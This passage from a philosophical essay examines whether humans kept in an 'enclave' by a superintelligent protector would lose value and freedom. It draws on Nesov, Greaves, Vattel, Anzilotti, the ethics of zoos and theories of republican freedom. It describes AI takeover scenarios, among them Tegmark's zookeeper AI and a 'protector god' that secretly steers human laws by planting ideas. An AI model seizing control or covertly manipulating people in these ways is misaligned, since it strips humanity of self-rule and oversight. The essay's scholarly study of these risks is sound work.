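A superintelligence could improve almost everything about an enclave except the amount of matter in it. Nesov thinks this limit is important because people, or their descendants, might otherwise grow into minds as capable as the protector itself. A given amount of matter can do only so much computing. A mind spread across several stars would think slowly, because signals take years to pass between them, so the amount of matter that can be gathered around one star limits how far a mind can grow in practice.

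The second limit is time. The stars will burn out, black holes will evaporate, and protons may decay. Anyone left will have to live on what they have stored, and those who have stored less will have to shrink or die sooner. Nesov's phrase "the future of humanity" includes minds that grow out of human civilisation but were never human, so the loss he has in mind goes well beyond a smaller and poorer human population.

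### One galaxy in four billion

Nesov says humanity could reach about four billion galaxies. That figure comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which calculates how far self-copying probes could travel from Earth. The number is finite because the accelerating expansion of space carries distant galaxies away faster than any probe could follow. Probes launched at 99% of the speed of light could reach 4.13 billion galaxies, compared with 762 million at 80% and 116 million at 50%. *Eternity in six hours* relies only on known physics, though much of the technology does not exist. It estimates that launching the whole project, with probes carrying a 30-gram payload, would take at most about six hours of the Sun's energy.

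An enclave of one whole galaxy would have one four-billionth of the reachable universe, or 0.000000025%. If the reachable universe were the surface of the Earth, that galaxy would be a plot of about 13 hectares. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, so an enclave limited to the Solar System would have one star's share of that plot, or about half a square millimetre.

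Nesov uses these proportions to argue against haste. About one more galaxy moves out of reach every few years, so if humanity waited a thousand years before creating a superintelligence, it would lose a few hundred galaxies, or roughly one in ten million. If it hurried and ended up in an enclave, it could lose nearly all of them. Some other disaster could destroy humanity during the wait, but Nesov answers that almost all such dangers are man-made, and that a world able to hold off superintelligence for a thousand years could probably control those too.

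People alive now might die of diseases that a superintelligence could cure. Nesov gives this concern little weight, partly because so few people arrange for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. But people may avoid cryonics because they doubt it works, as one of Nesov's commenters did. A sick person could reasonably prefer a cure to a share of distant galaxies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, make a similar complaint in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider an AI that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on free people getting what they want. They write that it would waste a universe to confine humanity to such a "terrarium" when people could have "filled the stars with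 love and laughter and life". The terrarium could still be large. By Nesov's count, a billionth of the reachable universe is four galaxies and a millionth is four thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares consider even a terrarium of happy humans unlikely, because an AI that cared about people only a little would probably want to alter them.

### When survival counts as a catastrophe

Some philosophers would put a comfortable enclave in the same category as human extinction. According to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for the risk of an outcome that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord later defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

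In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains why extinction alone is too narrow a definition of existential catastrophe. Some outcomes that people survive seem about as bad. A nuclear war might leave a small population living at subsistence level that never rebuilds, or a totalitarian government might use advanced technology to rule the world permanently. On a common view, extinction is so bad mainly because it prevents an enormous number of good future lives. If so, a future that loses nearly as many is also an existential catastrophe, even if some people survive.

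A good enclave fits this reasoning better than it fits the usual examples of existential catastrophe. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) divides such catastrophes into extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia, a world locked into "a terrible form, with little or no value". An enclave of healthy people who run their own affairs is not terrible and has a good deal of value. It is a catastrophe only compared with what could have happened instead, and its residents might not see it as one.

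By Greaves's measure, a small chance of something better would not change the verdict. She imagines a world dictatorship that people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing, and still counts it as a catastrophe because she measures the loss by expected value, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability. Suppose there were a 1% chance that the protector would one day hand over half of the reachable galaxies. If value rose in proportion to resources, that chance would be worth twenty million times as much as a one-galaxy enclave, but humanity would still have lost about 99.5% of what it might have had.

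Much also depends on what happens outside the enclave. Greaves argues that replacing humans with other beings need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the newcomers are intelligent and sentient or create many beings with good lives. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord, who likewise counts any new kinds of moral agents that humans create as part of "humanity". The enclave would be a small part of a future that had gone well if the protector and its kind filled the galaxies with flourishing lives, but almost everything would be lost if they felt nothing and made nothing of value. Nesov is stricter and would count alien minds only if humanity's descendants, on reflection, accepted them as a good part of their own future.

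### How much would be enough?

Most people's idea of a good life does not require a galaxy. A galaxy the size of the Milky Way, divided equally among eight billion people, would give each person about thirty stars. Even if they had only the Sun, each person's share of its output would be more than a thousand times the power all of humanity uses now.

Scott Alexander makes this reply about inequality among humans. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he teases well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear that a few AI billionaires will own everything. He suggests that their worst case is owning a terraformed moon in a billionaire's galaxy, and tells them "you'll be fine". He later wrote in *Open Thread 415* that if the economy grew a hundredfold, redistributing 1% of all wealth would keep people without savings as well off as they are today,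 and if it grew a millionfold, 0.0001% would be enough. He expects private charity and governments to provide this. An enclave would depend on its protector for its share, but his point that people would need only a tiny fraction of the wealth applies there too.

*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* (2026), which is also about inequality among humans, grants that luxuries bring less and less satisfaction, so a second mansion adds less than the first. It argues that years of life are different. If technology can keep people alive for as long as their energy lasts, someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. An enclave would then deprive people who already exist as well as those who might have been born, so the objection could persuade even someone who doesn't care how large future populations are. But it assumes that each extra year is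 worth about as much as the last, over spans vastly longer than human history. The paper claims only that years are "not obviously" like mansions, and that caution is fair because there is no evidence from lives that long.

If the population keeps growing, a larger territory delays the day when people must limit their numbers, but no territory in a finite universe removes it. If the residents of a one-galaxy enclave increased by 1% a year, their share would fall from thirty stars each to one in about 350 years. With all four billion galaxies, and ignoring the time needed to reach them, the same growth would bring them to one star each about 2,200 years later. The case for more space therefore has to rest on the claim that a larger future, with more lives or longer ones, is better than a smaller one, rather than on a wish to go on growing for ever.

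Moral theories differ on how much worse a small future would be. Total utilitarians add up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, so for them four billion equally good galaxies are four billion times as good as one. Under person-affecting views, outcomes matter because of how they affect particular people, so lives that never begin may be a much smaller loss. Others think that value levels off, so that one splendid civilisation is nearly as good as a billion. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) call a view "easygoing" if many different futures come close to the best possible under it, and "fussy" otherwise. They find it surprisingly hard to specify a plausible easygoing view, so under most of the views they consider, a small enclave would fall far below the best future. But *Existential risk is badly named* points out that worries about extinction and collapse hold up under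 many more moral theories than worries about a future that stops short of its potential. Someone can therefore be very sure that human extinction would be terrible while being quite unsure whether the enclave would be.

Humans may also have no claim to the rest of the universe. Nesov writes that humanity is the only known intelligence around to claim it, but the lack of a known rival does not give humans a right to it. One commenter on the essay asked why intelligent life should always want more, when so many wisdom traditions praise restraint. Another replied that the greedy would outgrow everyone else, but even if they did, that would not justify their having the galaxies. Still, people can lose a great deal that they had no right to. A student who misses a scholarship by one mark loses the life it would have made possible, though nobody has wronged her. Similarly, if humans have no claim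 to other galaxies, they can't accuse the protector of theft, but they may still regret the smaller future.

### Small and free, or vast and dominated

Sparrow objects to the protector's power over the residents and Nesov to the small share of the universe they would get, so meeting one objection would not meet the other. A protector that could never return would no longer dominate the residents, but they would have only one galaxy for ever if the expansion of space had by then carried every other galaxy out of reach. If the protector instead gave humanity two billion galaxies but kept the power to take them back, Nesov's objection would largely disappear, while Sparrow's would be as strong as before.

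Nesov assumes, in a footnote, that any humanity that survives will live under the governance of superintelligence, even if people fully succeed in making AI share their interests. He does not think this governance has to be coercive. Sparrow would probably still call it mastery, even in the good outcome to which Nesov gives a 2% chance.

A larger enclave could indirectly reduce domination. If the residents had enough matter, and were free to use it, they might build or become minds equal to the protector's. Nesov expects that civilisations at the limit of technology would have no technical advantage over one another. Humans who reached that limit might be able to defend their borders. Their territory would then no longer be an enclave in the sense used here, because nobody could overrun it.

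An enclave could also start small with a right to expand. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* proposes allocating the space within 1,000 light-years of Earth now and deciding on each further shell later. It would also forbid people to sell their shares, as the law forbids them to sell themselves into slavery, which would block the tempting offers for land that Tegmark feared. But these rules are meant for a world that humans still govern. In an enclave, they would work only if the protector chose to leave the outer shells empty for thousands of years.

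## The view that protection can leave self-rule intact

An enclave could be tiny and defenceless without its residents being captives. Weak communities have lived under the protection of strong ones for most of recorded history, and many have kept running their own affairs, as Monaco and Liechtenstein do today. Some people think an enclave could do the same. Lawyers worked out long ago what a protected state keeps and gives up, and philosophers who write about animals have asked what is wrong with a zoo. The work on animals is useful here because the gap in ability between an enclave's residents and their protectors would be closer to the gap between wolves and people than to any gap between two human governments.

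### Weak states that keep their own government

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, in *The Law of Nations, or the Principles of the Law of Nature* (1758), held that a nation too weak to defend itself may buy protection from a stronger one. It might pay tribute, supply troops or join in its protector's wars. It remains sovereign as long as it keeps the right to run its own government as it pleases. One of Vattel's examples, in *Of Nations Considered in Themselves*, the first book of the same work, is the king of Naples, who paid homage to the pope for his kingdom and still ranked among the principal sovereigns of Europe. (American judges later applied Vattel's view to Native American nations.)

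Vattel admits that paying tribute lowers a state's dignity, because it is a confession of weakness. By dignity he means rank, which a state can lose while keeping full control over its own affairs.

He also describes peoples who had stopped being states, though the Romans called them friends and allies. They kept their own laws and magistrates, but abroad they had to follow Rome's orders and dared not make war or alliances on their own. By this standard, an enclave with an elected parliament would not be sovereign if its protector decided whom it could deal with. That might hardly matter if there were nobody else to deal with, but if there were several superintelligences, as in Tegmark's machine zones, the freedom to negotiate with more than one of them might be the residents' most valuable power.

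Vattel thought a treaty of protection bound both sides. If the protector failed to protect the weaker nation, even because it was unable to, the weaker nation was free to look for help elsewhere. When the dukes of Austria did not defend Lucerne effectively, it allied itself with three Swiss cantons. The dukes complained to the emperor, and the people of Lucerne replied that anyone may seek safety after those who owe him help have abandoned him. Vattel held that the weaker nation could also treat the agreement as broken if the protector took more authority than the treaty granted. He thought the powerful were good at disguising such moves, so he advised adding a clause that cancels the treaty as soon as the protector claims any right not expressly given. He also warned weak nations to protest, because their silence would eventually count as consent unless they kept silent out of fear.

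An enclave could write all of this into its founding agreement, and its parliament could object to every breach it noticed, but cancelling the agreement would be of little use. Lucerne had the cantons to turn to, and a nation that pays tribute can stop paying, but an enclave that owes its protector nothing has no payments to withhold. If it declared the promise of non-interference void, it would give up its only protection.

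### Dependence in fact and dependence in law

A court case in 1931 produced a more precise version of Vattel's idea. The peace treaty with Austria after the First World War barred the country from giving up its independence without the consent of the Council of the League of Nations. In March 1931 Austria and Germany agreed to form a customs union, and the Council asked the Permanent Court of International Justice whether Austria was free to do so.

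In *Individual Opinion by M. Anzilotti*, Dionisio Anzilotti, one of the judges, defined an independent state as one with no authority over it except international law, and a dependent state as one with a superior that can legally impose its will. Relying on a richer neighbour does not make a state dependent in this sense, and neither do treaty obligations, however heavy. The peace treaty had restricted Austria's army and economy yet described Austria as independent, and Anzilotti saw no contradiction.

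Under this definition, an enclave could be fully independent even if its neighbour could easily destroy it, as long as the neighbour claimed no right to give it orders. This is the best legal answer to Sparrow's comparison with pets. A dog's owner has both power and authority over the dog, and the police will return it if it runs away. A superintelligence that stayed outside the border and claimed no authority would have power over the enclave but no comparable right to control it.

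But Anzilotti voted against the customs union. The Court decided against it by eight votes to seven, according to Hansard (1931), the record of debates in the British Parliament. Anzilotti disagreed with the rest of the majority's reasoning, and *The Customs Union Advisory Opinion* notes that his separate opinion was longer than either the majority's or the minority's. Austria and Germany dropped the plan two days before the Court announced its decision, after accurate reports of the outcome had reached the press.

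Anzilotti accepted that the union treated the two countries as equals and would leave Austria legally independent. But Austria had also promised to do nothing that might endanger its independence, and he thought the union would endanger it. Many people in both countries already wanted a merger, and Germany's economy was so much larger that Austria's would probably come to depend on it. He gave little weight to Austria's right to withdraw, because he thought human intentions have only a limited influence on such strong social forces. He thought a similar union with Czechoslovakia would probably have raised no difficulty, and that the danger would have been much smaller if other countries had also joined.

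The same thing could happen to an enclave without anyone breaking a promise. Suppose its hospitals came to depend on the protector's medicines and its power stations on the protector's designs. The residents would keep their legal right to do without them, but hospitals would close if their parliament used it. Getting supplies from several superintelligences would help, as more members would have helped Austria.

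Anzilotti's definition also assumes a law that binds the strong as well as the weak. Nobody could make a superintelligence obey such a law, but nobody made Germany obey it either when it annexed Austria in 1938. Austria still lost its self-government that year, so it must have had self-government to lose. People who think protection is compatible with self-rule can argue the same way about an enclave. Its residents would govern themselves until the protector stopped them, even though it might be able to do so at any time.

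### What makes a place a zoo

The philosopher Lori Gruen points out in the National Humanities Center's *The Ethics of Captivity* (2011) that captives are confined, controlled and reliant on their captors for basic needs. She applies the word "captive" only to normally functioning adults, because young children need others to look after them anyway. She means literal captivity, in prisons, zoos and farms.

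Tegmark's zookeeper scenario fits every part of this definition, but an enclave that grew its own food, trained its own doctors and let people leave would fit none of it. A protector might be able to confine and control the residents, but that ability alone would not make them prisoners.

In *Against Zoos*, the philosopher Dale Jamieson argues for a moral presumption against keeping wild animals in captivity. Zoo animals mostly can't gather their own food or develop their own social order, so a zoo must offer some important benefit that people could not get any other way. Jamieson considers amusement, education, research and the preservation of species, and finds none strong enough to justify existing zoos.

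Preservation matters most for an enclave, because it is one of the reasons Tegmark gives for an AI to keep humans. Jamieson credits zoos with saving the European bison and the Mongolian wild horse. But preserving a species this way means managing its births. Many large mammals need a breeding herd of at least a hundred, half of them born in captivity, and in 1971 only eight mammal species in zoos met that standard. Breeding programmes also produce unwanted males, some of which end up in private hunting camps. Jamieson complains that this sacrifices "the lower-case gorilla for the upper-case Gorilla", and he doubts that a captive wild horse is still a wild horse in more than a minimal biological sense. A protector that cared about humanity only as a species would have similar reasons to decide which people had children, and this might change the humanity it was trying to preserve.

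Jamieson thinks large, remote preserves are better than city zoos at protecting animals. A protector that wanted to keep humans as they are might likewise do best to give them plenty of room and stay away.

What would be wrong with a comfortable zoo for people? In *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, the political theorist Alasdair Cochrane (2009) argues that comfort may be enough for most animals but not for most humans. He thinks most humans are autonomous, meaning that they can form their own idea of a good life, revise it and pursue it. A well-treated pet dog can follow its desires for food, company and exercise even though it is not free, but a slave with a kindly master cannot plan and lead her own life. He makes the same point about sport. Raising a horse for show-jumping need not harm it if it does not suffer, but raising a child solely to be a gymnast does harm the child, because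 it forces a way of life on someone who could have chosen another.

Cochrane also discusses *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know that his whole life is a television programme. Truman is happy, and his friends and loving wife are all actors. Cochrane expects most people to think Truman should learn the truth even if it makes him less happy, because others have decided in advance what he can aim for.

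A superintelligence's plans would be much more elaborate than those of humans, but Cochrane's argument would not justify putting humans on the horse's side of this line. His test is whether a being can form and revise its own idea of a good life, and people can do that however clever a superintelligence is. He is unsure about great apes and dolphins, and suggests that we should perhaps treat them as autonomous in case they are. Gruen's standard is lower. She points out that many animals store food for later, choose their companions, and make and break alliances, and she thinks their freedom to make such choices is valuable in itself.

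Cochrane's argument only partly supports the protected enclave. He says that autonomous people have an interest in not being dominated, which an enclave might not satisfy. But his reason is that Truman and the slave cannot shape their own lives, and people whose protector left them alone could. He also allows adults to choose to hand over control of some of their options. A people might accept protection in that way, although their grandchildren would be born into it without having chosen it.

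Gruen thinks we deny others their dignity, whether or not they are caged, when we impose our own tastes on them and stop them controlling their lives. We respect it when we recognise that their lives "are theirs to live". She quotes Suzanne Cataldi's description of the Moscow Circus, where bears in clown collars held balloons and a mother bear in a frilly apron pushed a toy pram around the ring. This treatment was wrong even if the bears felt no pain. Wild animals also smell, fight and throw excrement, and keepers often make them stop because people find it distasteful. An enclave's protector would be similarly tempted to correct human habits it disliked. It would treat people's lives as their own if it let them make their own choices, even if for a thousand years it found their elections dull, their churches ugly and their diets poor.

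### Wild animals as sovereign communities

In *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013) restate and defend the theory of their book *Zoopolis* (2011), in which animals' political rights depend on how they live with people. They argue that pets and farm animals should be fellow citizens, with a claim on public health care. Wild animals, which mostly avoid people, should have sovereignty over the territory where they live, so people could not build new roads, mines or settlements there.

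An obvious objection to wild animal sovereignty is that a coral reef has no government. Cochrane and the philosopher Oscar Horta both raised it, asking how lions and gazelles could form a community at all. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that sovereignty exists to protect a way of life that depends on a particular place against conquest, colonisation and alien rule, so a community need not earn it through political achievement. Lions prey on gazelles, but both would lose their home if the land were bulldozed.

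If this is right, a community can have a claim to self-rule that holds against far more intelligent beings, even if its members cannot understand them. Humans in an enclave would have a stronger claim than any reef, since they have laws and can say what they want, but it would still be only a moral claim. In *Zoopolis*, wild animals are sovereign because people ought to respect their territory, though at present people mostly do not.

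Cochrane also objected that nobody, human or animal, should have exclusive rights to territory, because everyone should be free to move anywhere on Earth. Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that Europeans used arguments like this to justify colonising the Americas. A hogfish that can live only on one reef gains nothing from free movement and loses a great deal if everyone else may enter the reef. For the same reason, an enclave would need to let people leave without having to let the machines in.

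Donaldson and Kymlicka accept human help for wild animals that leaves the basic conditions of the animals' lives as they were, such as a single act of rescue. They also accept help that restores those conditions after something has overwhelmed them, such as a plague that threatens a whole ecosystem. They reject help that would replace those conditions with others. People could protect the Belize barrier reef from fishing and pollution, for example, but stopping the fish from eating one another would mean putting them in separate compartments, which would turn the reef into an aquarium. Donaldson and Kymlicka also think it wrong to make creatures dependent when they could manage for themselves.

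These rules would let a protector deflect an asteroid or halt a pandemic, but not end crime by watching every street. It is less clear whether they would allow a cure for ageing. Donaldson and Kymlicka treat mortality as a fixed condition of human life, and say that beings who had overcome it would need a new theory of justice. But people, unlike fish, can ask for a cure, and Donaldson and Kymlicka approve of answering requests for help on terms that both sides negotiate. Such help seems compatible with self-rule if people could later refuse it, though Anzilotti's worry about how real a right to refuse would be applies here too.

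Horta (2013), in *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature*, argues that the theory depends on far too optimistic a view of life in the wild. Most animals belong to species that produce huge numbers of young, nearly all of which die in pain soon after they come into existence. Horta compares their situation to a humanitarian catastrophe or an irretrievably failed state, and concludes that people should not limit their help in the way Donaldson and Kymlicka propose.

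Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that we do not reason this way about people. Murder is almost a hundred times more common in some countries than in others, yet nobody would let Japan take over Honduras to make it safer. Hondurans also have an interest in living in their own way and making their own mistakes, and a police state with a curfew might have fewer murders and still be a worse place to live. Wild animals still resist captivity after years of it, by escaping, attacking their keepers or refusing to work. Donaldson and Kymlicka concede that many animals in the species Horta has in mind have little chance of a good, self-directed life, but they think saving these animals would turn the world into a zoo and take such a life away from the animals that can have one.

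The reply is weak for newly hatched fish that are soon eaten, because they gain very little from their reef's sovereignty. It is much stronger for people, most of whom live long enough to have a way of life worth protecting. Horta's objection could still apply to people, because an enclave's government might enslave or starve some of its citizens. Donaldson and Kymlicka note that the international community accepts outside intervention in extreme cases such as genocide. A protector could likewise intervene only in extreme cases, though the residents would again depend on its judgement.

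### Five tests

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about any protected community, although none of the writers proposes them as a set:

- **Who makes the rules?** In a self-governing community the residents do, and the protector claims no authority to overrule them.
- **Who controls births and movement?** Zookeepers decide which animals breed and where they sleep.
- **Whose purposes does the place serve?** It might exist for the residents, or for someone who wants to study, enjoy or preserve them.
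- **Can residents appeal?** They need someone to complain to who can make the protector stop.
- **Can they leave?** Vattel thought that when a nation submits to a foreign power, citizens who object should be free to sell their belongings and go.

Some of the answers matter more than others. It is hard to imagine a self-governing people whose neighbour decides which of them may have children. The protector's purposes are less decisive. Anzilotti observed that the peace treaty protected Austria's independence for Europe's sake rather than Austria's, but Austrians still governed themselves. A protector's purposes matter mainly because they help predict what it will do next. A protector that wants specimens, unlike one that wants nothing, has a reason to manage births.

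The table applies the tests to Tegmark's four scenarios. He leaves some points open, including who controls births in most of these worlds, so some answers are inferences from the rest of his description.

| Scenario | Who makes the rules? | Who controls births and movement? | Whose purposes? | Can residents appeal? | Can they leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zookeeper | The AI | The AI | The AI's | No | No |
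| Protector god | Humans, with secret steering by the AI | Humans, as far as they can tell | Human happiness, as the AI understands it | No, and many doubt there is anyone to appeal to | No, because its power is nearly unlimited |
| Gatekeeper | Humans, except on superintelligence and some other technology | Humans, though perhaps only within the Solar System | Preventing a rival superintelligence | No | Perhaps not beyond the Solar System |
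| Human-only zones | The residents, under a property rule the AIs agreed on | The residents | The residents' own | Only to the AIs | Probably, to the mixed zones |

The zookeeper's world fails every test. The protector god's world looks much better, but an AI that can plant ideas in people's minds while they sleep may have shaped the laws they vote for without their knowing.

Humans under the gatekeeper are in roughly the position of the people of Latium, who, as Vattel describes them, depended on Rome in several respects but otherwise lived under their own laws and magistrates. Such a people has given up part of its sovereignty, so Vattel distinguished this arrangement from a simple treaty of protection. He thought a people could agree to it, on conditions that both sides had to keep. Humans might agree to a gatekeeper when they built it, but they could not hold it to any conditions afterwards.

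The human-only zones do best, but their weak point is that residents may have no outside party to appeal to. If there were many AIs, residents might at least persuade one to side with them against another, as Lucerne turned to the cantons. If there were only one protector, they would have to take any complaint about it to the protector itself.

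## Does power that is never used take away freedom?

Matthew Kramer, a philosopher who defends negative freedom, imagines a gentle giant with overwhelming power over everyone nearby. The giant lives as a recluse, foraging and meditating. A protector that kept its promise for ever would be much like this giant. Thomas Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, reports that Kramer thinks the giant dominates the neighbours without making them any less free. Pettit agrees that the giant dominates them but thinks this does make them less free, because he defines freedom as the absence of domination.

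### Freedom as a matter of odds

Kramer's main ally, the political philosopher Ian Carter, holds in *Social Power and Negative Freedom* (2007) that people make you unfree to do something only if they make it impossible. If your neighbour builds a three-metre wall that you cannot climb, you are not free to enter the garden, but you are free to enter if the wall is two metres high and you could climb it with a huge effort. You are free to enter even if the neighbour opens a door and credibly threatens to kill anyone who uses it. Carter explains this seemingly absurd result by distinguishing single freedoms from a person's overall freedom. The threat leaves you able to enter the garden, but not to enter it and then go home for dinner, so it reduces your overall freedom by removing a great many combinations of actions.

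Carter and Shnayderman point out that defenders of negative freedom in this sense count both actual interference and interference that would follow if a person acted differently. Under Tegmark's gatekeeper, someone who never thinks of building a superintelligence is still unfree to build one, because the gatekeeper would stop any attempt. Carter and Kramer ask what the protector would do if the residents behaved differently, while Pettit also asks what it could do if its own wishes changed.

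For Carter and Kramer, a change in the protector's wishes matters only in proportion to how likely it is. Goldwater notes that they therefore accept that interference with a slave is a matter of probability, which depends on the particular master rather than on what slavery is. The two theories usually agree about real slaves, because masters with unchecked power have tended to use it. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter (2008) raises the possibility that the theories identify two different things that tend to occur together. In an enclave the two could occur separately, since a protector might have complete power and almost no inclination to use it.

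Pettit objects that, on the probability view, a slave who flatters the master would seem to gain freedom by grovelling, because flattery lowers the chance of a beating. Simpson quotes Pettit's reply that nobody becomes free by "cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet". Carter and Kramer can answer that the slave has still lost some overall freedom, because the slave cannot be both frank and left alone. This answer seems good enough for ordinary masters, and the objection doesn't arise with a protector that flattery could not influence. Pettit is then left with only the claim that the residents act by permission, which may not persuade people who don't already find that troubling.

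### A hundred years under two protectors

Suppose Protector A can interfere with its enclave unchecked and has a 0.1% chance of doing so in any year. Protector B must follow rules that its residents can contest, and it has a 1% chance each year of interfering under those rules, for example by closing a stretch of coast after residents have argued against the closure and lost. If these chances stay constant and each year is independent, the chance that A interferes at least once in a century is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. For B, it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63.4%.

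On average, A would interfere 0.1 times in a century and B once, so Carter and Kramer would call A's enclave freer if each interference were equally serious. They would call B's freer if each of A's interferences removed more than ten times as much freedom as each of B's. This is quite possible, because B's rules, which residents can contest, would probably exclude the worst things a protector might do, whereas A could take everything.

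Pettit would call B's enclave freer, even though B interferes more often. B's residents share control over the terms of that interference, as citizens do when a fair state taxes them. A's residents will probably be left undisturbed for a century, but only because A allows it.

Lovett and Pettit (2019) explain in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that republicans do take probability into account. The chance of uncontrolled interference is the chance that the protector comes to want to interfere, multiplied by the chance that it would then succeed. Carter and Kramer care about the product, while Lovett and Pettit want the chance of success to be as low as possible, however unlikely the protector is to want to interfere. Protector A has a 0.1% chance each year of coming to want to interfere, and a 100% chance of succeeding if it does. Making A kinder lowers the first chance but not the second.

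The republican verdict on B depends on whether the rules would hold if B wanted to break them. If B follows them only because it likes to, nothing would stop it if it changed its mind. B's residents would then be as much in its power as A's residents are in A's, and B would interfere ten times as often.

The residents would also have trouble knowing which protector they had. They should expect a century without interference from A, but B has better than a one in three chance of producing the same record. Even a protector with a 3% yearly chance of interfering would have about a one in twenty chance of going a century without interfering. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, writes about members of racial and sexual minorities who fear rogue police officers or harassers. She argues that in some circumstances a republican judgement about whether people are free can depend on what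 it is reasonable to believe about the risk. On a view like hers, good evidence about the protector's intentions could affect the residents' freedom as well as their peace of mind.

### If any group could overpower anyone

Simpson thinks that nobody could meet Pettit's standard, with or without a superintelligence. He imagines a slave with three kind masters. No single master is strong enough to interfere with the slave, but any two could do it together. Simpson argues that the slave still does as he likes only by their joint permission, and that he would be wise to keep on good terms with them.

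He then describes a Dalit, a member of the lowest group in the Indian caste system, drawing water from a well that upper-caste villagers also use. In the past they might have lynched him for it. Suppose every villager has now sincerely rejected caste, and the Dalit draws water without thinking of danger. Only the villagers' convictions have changed, and Pettit holds that a change of heart in the powerful cannot make anyone free, so by his standard the Dalit is still unfree. But a crowd can overpower any individual, so by the same standard everyone who lives among other people is unfree, including kings and generals.

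Pettit relies on the state to protect individuals from crowds, and on the people to restrain the state by resisting it if necessary. Simpson replies that a people strong enough to overthrow a government could also crush any single citizen, so everyone is dominated either by the people or, if the people are too weak to overthrow the government, by the state.

Lovett and Pettit answer that a group does not have the power to do something just because its members could do it if they acted together. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Two strangers who live nearby would each like to attack her, but neither could manage it alone. They could do it together only if each knew of the other's wish and they had a plan, such as a place to meet. Asking a stranger to join in an attack is risky, so most pairs like this never discover each other.

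Lovett and Pettit use the term "capable team" for a group that could interfere with someone if its members wanted to. Their example is a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, where each white customer knows that the others would help throw out a Black customer. The white customers dominate him even if they let him drink his coffee. Lovett and Pettit think that the people of a healthy democracy are a capable team for resisting a government that breaks the constitution, but not for attacking a random citizen, because the civic groups that resist the government would also oppose anyone who tried to organise such an attack.

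This seems right about the jogger but less convincing about the three masters, who could easily arrange to act together. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave may have reason to fear them. They say his fear comes from the probability that the masters will acquire joint power, not from power they already have. But this makes his safety depend on probabilities, in the way Carter and Kramer recommend. In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, Moen (2023) concludes that republican freedom might be possible, but that its requirement of protection is too vague for a definite verdict.

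Simpson concludes that freedom must be compatible with relying on other people's virtue. If my neighbours' decency is enough to make me free among them, defenders of a good protector might ask why the protector's decency would not be enough too.

### Power or rank

In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Niko Kolodny (2025) calls the concern with domination an "unstable amalgam" of two others: wanting protection from invasion and objecting to being someone's social inferior. Once we separate them, he thinks, we no longer need a further complaint about being exposed to another's will.

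According to Pettit's summary, Kolodny thinks that people can be inferiors only within real relationships, and only if the inequality registers with them, for example because the stronger party uses or welcomes its power or the weaker submits to it. Inferiority also matters less when it is brief, limited to a few matters or easy to escape. Residents would therefore have little inferiority to complain of if their protector had no dealings with them and never pressed its advantage. The captives of Tegmark's zookeeper know who keeps them, so they would be a much clearer case of inferiority.

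Kolodny also holds that only natural individuals can stand above or below one another. He has states and corporations in mind when he excludes artificial persons, and it is unclear whether his rule would also exclude a superintelligence. If it did, people whom a superintelligence kept as pets could complain that it invaded their lives but not that it treated them as inferiors, which is hard to accept. Kolodny could avoid this by counting a single artificial mind as an individual, but he would have to change his rule.

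Pettit replies that people in bondage complain first of being at the master's mercy, and that low rank follows from this. If an enclave's protector were entirely hidden, residents could not feel inferior to it, but they would still be at its mercy because it could ruin their lives tomorrow. Kolodny would treat that danger as a question of protection from invasion. Pettit's account has the advantage of applying before any invasion happens, but so does a simple concern about risk.

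### A neighbour nobody can outnumber

Lovett and Pettit's answer to Simpson does not help the residents of an enclave, because a single protector can act without coordinating with anyone. Simpson notes that Kramer's example of a giant cannot show that republican freedom is impossible in general, because real people face no such giant and a state might protect them from one, as in Lilliput, the country of tiny people in *Gulliver's Travels*. An enclave's protector would be such a giant, and the enclave would have no state strong enough to restrain it.

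The gap also weakens the comparison with decent neighbours, because trust is safer when many people would have to betray it at once. Suppose each of Simpson's three masters has an independent 1% chance of turning cruel in a given year. The chance that at least two do is about 0.03%, while a slave with a single master who can act alone faces the full 1%. Human oppressors are also vulnerable. Simpson cites Thomas Hobbes's observation that the weakest person can kill the strongest by secret plotting or with allies, but residents could not kill a superintelligence either way.

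By Pettit's definition, the residents would still be unfree in the same way as slaves, but people could do less about it. Slaves have gained their freedom through rebellion, new laws and outside help, all of which depend on somebody being able to stand up to the masters. The residents' best hope would be that something in the protector itself, or in its circumstances, held it back.

### Motives it cannot change

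Designers might build a protector that could never want to interfere. Sparrow doubts that a machine with hardwired limits on its desires would count as an agent, and therefore as genuinely intelligent. Luck answers that decent people cannot form a desire to torture an innocent child for fun, yet they are still agents. He grants that a friendly superintelligence might be unable to form a much larger set of desires. But philosophers usually conceive of God as unable to want anything immoral or irrational, and they do not usually think this makes him less of an agent.

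Luck seems to have the stronger argument here. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably pursue a goal as circumstances vary, guided by its picture of them, and a machine with fixed motives could do that. Even if Sparrow were right, his argument would gain little, because only agents can dominate. A machine that was not an agent would threaten the residents' freedom no more than a sea wall does. Simpson thinks that people can protect one another only by choosing to, but allows that machines might one day provide "unintentional protection".

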